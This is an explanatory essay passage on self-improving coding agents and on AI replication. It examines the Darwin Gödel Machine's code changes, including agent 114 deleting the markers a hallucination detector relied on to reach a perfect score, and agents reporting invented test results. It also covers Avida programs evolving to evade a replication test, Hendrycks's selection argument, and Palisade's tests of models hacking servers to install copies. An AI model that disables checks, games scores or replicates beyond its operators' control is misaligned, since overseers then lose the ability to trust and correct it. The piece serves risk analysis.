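Hu and colleagues argued that searching over code makes the resulting agents easier to interpret, which helps with debugging and safety. The meta agent in ADAS also names its designs, but a reader still has to check the names against the code. It named its best ARC agent "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", which is a fair description. But it named one of its best maths agents "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop", although both the questions and GPT-3.5 were limited to text.

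The Darwin Gödel Machine's new editing command is an example of code that a reader can follow. Agent 24 replaced the command for rewriting a whole file with one that takes an old passage and a new one. The table shows the main lines of the new command.

| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `content = read_file(path)` | Reads the whole file |
| `occurrences = content.count(old_str)` | Counts how many times the old passage appears |
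| `if occurrences == 0:` | If it never appears, returns an error and changes nothing |
| `elif occurrences > 1:` | If it appears more than once, returns an error and changes nothing |
| `new_content = content.replace(old_str, new_str)` | Otherwise, puts the new passage in place of the old one |
| `write_file(path, new_content)` | Saves the file |

The count prevents the model from changing the wrong copy of a repeated line. The error message goes back to the model, which can try again with a longer passage that appears only once. A programmer could work this out from the code and would have good reason to expect an improvement.

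It is harder to judge how large an improvement will be. Zhang and colleagues compare agent 24 with agent 6, which also added finer editing. Agent 6 kept the old command and gave it separate modes for editing by line and by token. Its tool grew by 162 lines, and the agent scored 23.3%. Agent 24's tool grew by 30 lines, and that agent scored 40.5%.

Close reading does reveal faults in agent 6's version. If the model replaces the token "42", the tool changes every 42 in the file. A safety check also rejects some reasonable edits in the new modes, such as adding 60 lines to a 100-line file or substantially rewriting its first three lines. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test how much these faults lowered the score, and agent 24's parent already had another improvement, the ability to view part of a file. The published account is also confusing, because the feature suggestions behind the two agents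 appear to be printed under each other's headings.

### How the code grows

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". Both this warning and Hu and colleagues' claim about code can be true, because each change can be easy to read while the whole program becomes harder to understand.

Six published changes produced the best SWE-bench agent. The line counts in the table come from the position markers in those changes and show the net growth of the agent's code.

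| Change | Lines added to the agent | Lines of new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retry if a solution is empty or changes only tests | 73 | 77 |
| View part of a file | 57 | 54 |
| Replace one passage | 30 | 65 |
| Summarise the conversation when it gets too long | 77 | 0 |
| Produce up to three solutions and choose one | 41 | 0 |
| Show the model its earlier solutions | 30 | 0 |

Every change made the agent longer. Its main file grew from 203 lines to 347, and its editing tool from 155 to 242. The main file of the best Polyglot agent had grown from 188 lines to over 400 after the changes to its editing tool and its method of retrying. These are still small programs. But when o1 diagnoses a failure, it is prompted for a feature to add or improve, never for something to remove, and the benchmark score doesn't penalise length. The last three SWE-bench changes also came without tests, although they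 affect how the whole agent works and are harder to check by eye than a new editing command.

Some of the added code does nothing. The change that summarises long conversations gives one function a new input, `system_message`, but the function overwrites this input before using it. The comments aren't always reliable either. According to one comment, the code returns the "original messages with the most recent ones" if the summary fails, but it keeps only the first message and the last two.

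A change to the best Polyglot agent has a more serious fault. It revises the command for inserting text, with a comment that begins "Insert at the correct position". Text meant for line 1 now goes below line 1, and the command rejects any lower line number, so the agent can't use it to add anything at the top of a file. The agent can edit the top of a file in other ways, which may be why it still became the best in its run. A fault won't show up in the score if the agent rarely needs the faulty part, and later changes may then build on that part.

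### A readable change that disabled a detector

Agent 114 removed the markers that a hallucination detector relied on. Its change is short and clear, and the new log format is easier to read than the old one, so a reviewer who saw only the changed file could reasonably approve the change as tidying.

From names such as `TOOL_USED_MARKER` in the deleted lines, a reader can tell that something was being marked but not why, because the reason was in a separate checking function. Zhang and colleagues could recognise the exploit because they had added the markers themselves, and the sudden perfect score gave them a reason to look.

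A reviewer without that knowledge would need to ask what else used the deleted markers. Programming tools can list every place where a name appears, so an automatic search could help if it covers the scoring code and the detector uses the same names. It would miss the connection if the detector looks for the markers' text under another name. Better comments in the agent's code wouldn't help, because the agent never saw the checking function and couldn't have described its purpose.

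### How long a review would take

Including tests, the six changes to the best SWE-bench agent added 504 lines, an average of 84 per change. If all 80 changes in a run were this long, a reviewer would have about 6,700 lines to read. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, this would take about 34 hours. The run took two weeks, so one person could keep up.

Reading the agents' logs would take much longer. About 41 agents attempted at least 60 SWE-bench tasks each, which produced at least 2,460 logs. At ten minutes per log, that is 410 hours, or about ten working weeks. Some faults are visible only in the logs. For example, nothing in the agent's code revealed the invented test results that led to the hallucination experiment. A reviewer could read a random sample of logs, but would probably miss anything rare.

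Faster searches would make even the code hard to review. If the same run took one day, four or five people would have to work full time to read its changes at the same pace.

A team that only wants to use the final agent could review just that agent's lineage. For the best SWE-bench agent, that would be six changes and about two and a half hours of reading. The other agents still ran during the search, so this shortcut is safe only if the sandbox contained them. Two and a half hours also isn't enough to learn the rest of the system, including the scoring code a reviewer would need to understand to recognise a change like agent 114's.

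## Selection by benchmark and selection by survival

People can take their time reviewing a Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) run because the agents stop when the program stops them. If agents instead evolved by copying themselves without an operator, solving more tasks would help an agent only if it led to more running copies.

### What the experimenters supply

The DGM borrows its main idea from natural selection, but Zhang and colleagues provide most of what an organism has to manage for itself.

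| What the DGM's operators supply | What an agent would need without them |
|---|---|
| A benchmark score for each new agent | No score, but a way to leave more copies than its rivals |
| A rule that chooses parents | The ability to start copies of itself |
| An archive of every working variant | Copies that keep running, or stored ones that something restarts |
| A sandbox with time limits | Machines on which nobody shuts it down |
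| About $22,000 for a run on SWE-bench | Income, or computing it doesn't pay for |

The archive may matter most, because it uses almost no resources to keep variants available, even those that score below their parents, as two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did. Without an archive, such variants would have to keep running until they produced something better, and many would disappear before they did.

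A self-supporting agent would also have to pay for its failed offspring, which made up almost half of the DGM's new agents. Copying itself unchanged might be cheaper, but a population of exact copies can't evolve, because selection requires inherited differences. Such differences could come from edits to the scaffold, from notes that agents add to their memory, or from people who modify some of the copies.

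### Survival fitness

A variant's survival fitness is the rate at which its number of running copies grows:

$$r = b - d$$

Here $b$ is the average number of new working copies each running copy makes per day, and $d$ is the share of running copies lost per day to shutdowns, faults or unpaid bills. If $r$ is 0.1, the number of copies doubles about every seven days. If $r$ is negative, the variant is dying out.

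Suppose that agents earn money by solving tasks and spend it on computing. An agent solves a share $p$ of its tasks, each attempt costs $c$, and each solved task earns $v$, so its average profit per attempt is $pv - c$. Now suppose that a search raises success from 20% to 50%, as the DGM did on SWE-bench, and triples the running cost. The evolved agent makes more profit per attempt only if

$$0.5v - 3c > 0.2v - c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v > \frac{2c}{0.3} \approx 6.7c$$

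A solved task must therefore earn more than about 6.7 times the original cost of an attempt. The next table assumes that an attempt originally costs $1, each agent makes 100 attempts a day, a new copy costs $500 to set up, and 10% of copies are lost each day.

| Payment per solved task | Original agent, daily profit | Original agent, daily growth | Evolved agent, daily profit | Evolved agent, daily growth |
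|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $20 | −6% | $0 | −10% |
| $7 | $40 | −2% | $50 | 0% |
| $10 | $100 | +10% | $200 | +30% |

At $6 per task, the agent with the much better benchmark score dies out faster than the original. At $10, it grows three times as fast as the original, unless its heavier computing use also makes it easier to notice. If being noticed more often raised its losses from 10% to 35% a day, its growth would fall to 5% a day and the original would overtake it.

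The calculation also assumes that both agents attempt the same number of tasks. If tasks are plentiful and money for computing is limited, earnings per dollar matter more. The original agent earns $0.2v$ for each dollar it spends, while the evolved agent earns $0.5v$ for every three dollars, or about $0.17v$ per dollar. The original then grows faster whatever the price $v$.

The tripled cost is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues report that the DGM's better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, but not how much more. They add that cost and performance were "not strictly correlated", since some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The DGM's score doesn't include running costs, so the search did not favor the cheaper of two equally good agents. An agent that had to pay its own running costs would be under pressure to reduce them on every task, and features such as extra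 attempts would last only if they earned more than they cost.

Selection by survival would also act differently on some safeguards. An instruction to stop whenever a person asks may have no effect on a benchmark score, but in a population that people are trying to shut down, copies that had lost the instruction would tend to outlast those that kept it.

### Digital organisms

Researchers have studied selection through reproduction since the early 1990s, using programs far simpler than any AI agent. The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra, one of the first such systems, with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Random errors changed some copies, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first. Ray set no task and gave no scores. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead.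 A parasite tested alone would have failed to reproduce, but among suitable hosts it did well because a shorter program takes less time to copy.

Avida, a later system, works in a similar way. Its programs are built from 26 possible instructions and compete for the memory and processor time they need to copy themselves. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) calls this an instantiation of Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation, because the programs really do inherit, vary and differ in how well they reproduce. No part of Avida has to choose which programs reproduce. Selection is implicit, as *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) explains, because faster replicators are more likely to leave offspring.

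The people who run Avida can still reward particular skills. In *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), programs benefited from performing any of nine logic operations. But a program succeeded only if it multiplied faster than the others, which also depended on how efficiently it copied itself. This resembles the worked case above, where solving tasks matters only because it makes more copies possible.

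Experiments in Avida have also shown "survival of the flattest", in which a slower replicator can beat a faster one when mutations are very frequent, if they do less damage to its offspring. For example, a program that makes ten copies, of which 40% work, leaves four working offspring, while one that makes eight copies, of which 70% work, leaves between five and six. Since a language model's edits often break an agent, selection by survival might favour agents that are hard to break, or that rarely edit themselves.

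*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop its programs from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

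Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a chance of appearing slow during the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any program that became faster than its ancestors.

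These programs were unaware of the test, which deleted every fast replicator it detected and left those it missed. The same could happen with AI agents if people regularly removed those that failed a safety test but let the others keep copying themselves. One anecdote about tiny programs can't show how likely this is with AI agents, which would probably go through far fewer generations.

### Whether selection would favour harmful traits

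Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits. Natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads. AI systems meet these conditions if developers produce many versions, build on the successful ones and abandon the rest. Competition then pushes companies and armed forces to adopt the systems that give them an advantage, even if those systems replace people, deceive others or gain power.

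This argument doesn't require agents to copy themselves, because people can do the copying. It doesn't require malice either. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI is selfish in this sense if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, since this reduces human control.

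Searches over agents support part of the argument, because they can favour an exploit that nobody wanted. But the result depends on what selection rewards, and AgentBreeder found safer scaffolds when safety counted towards selection. Selection therefore favours harmful traits only when they help a system spread.

It also depends on the strength of selection and the number of generations. Suppose 1% of a population has a trait that lets its carriers leave 1% more copies per generation than the rest. The trait needs about 920 generations to reach 99% of the population. With a 10% advantage, it needs about 96. If developers release three generations of a system each year, 96 generations take 32 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice the trait and remove it. If agents copy themselves every 45 minutes and have room to keep spreading, even 920 generations take about a month.

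A small number of generations is less reassuring when each change can be large. Six published changes were enough to produce the DGM's best SWE-bench agent, because a language model can write a whole new tool in one edit. A harmful change could be just as large. But the DGM's search was designed to find improvements, and ordinary competition between products may select much less precisely.

A stronger objection is that people decide which systems to run, and can reject a dangerous one even if it performs well, much as breeders reject aggressive dogs. Hendrycks answers that competition limits this freedom, because an organisation that rejects a more effective system may lose to one that adopts it. People can also select only against faults they notice. Experiments on coding benchmarks can't show how far competition overrides caution, because that depends on companies, governments and laws.

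Hendrycks proposes carefully designing agents' motivations, restricting their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Restrictions and institutions can change which traits help a system spread, but they would have much less effect on agents that had already escaped their operators' control.

### Tests of autonomous replication

To evolve without an operator, agents would first have to be able to copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with RepliBench, a set of tasks such as buying computing from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

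AISI warns that these tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. Real replication also requires completing several steps, and an agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout.

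More recently, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a language model there. The server had a deliberately planted flaw and no further defences. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't access theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

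| Model that carried out the attempt | Released | Attempts without a refusal | Working copy installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

Opus 4 broke into the server in every attempt, so the later gains came from installing the copy. Refusals greatly lower some of these rates. For example, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, so it installed a copy in only 15% of all attempts.

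In a separate demonstration, the small model Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help, and the researchers stopped the chain while the last copy could still continue. This shows that copies can make further copies, but not how often such a chain would succeed. In the main test, the same model installed a working copy in only 33% of its attempts, excluding refusals.

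Palisade also built a simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulator assumes unlimited targets and that the researchers call its result an upper limit. Growth of 81% every 45 minutes would produce a similar number, which suggests that the simulator treats every replica as another Opus. In the experiment, however, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts, so the copies would be less able to replicate than Opus was. At 19% growth every 45 minutes, there would be about 16 copies after twelve hours.

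Real targets would be harder to find and attack. Air and colleagues gave the agents the target's address, and each target had the powerful graphics processors that the copied model needed. They expect finding suitable machines to be the main obstacle outside the lab. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and pointed out that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. They also expect capable models to become smaller.

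Palisade's agents had instructions to replicate, so their results are evidence of ability but not of inclination. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents ordinary operational goals, such as keeping a service running under heavy load, and access to a cluster of machines. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models it tested tried to replicate under such pressure. But starting more copies is a normal way to handle a heavy load, so this isn't good evidence that the models wanted to survive. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

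### Populations outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports an evolving population of AI agents outside a laboratory. When Palisade published its results in May 2026, O'Reilly said that as far as he knew, nobody had even made a locally run language model copy itself this way in the wild. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 31 October 2026) reported a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, but described the threat as less novel than it seems.

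Ordinary malware has copied itself between computers for decades, and copying alone doesn't make a population evolve. Palisade's chain had three steps, and each copy received the same weights and the original prompt. The copies differed in details such as their start-up scripts, but the researchers didn't test whether those differences persisted or affected later copying. Evidence of evolution would require inherited differences that made some lineages spread faster than others over many generations.
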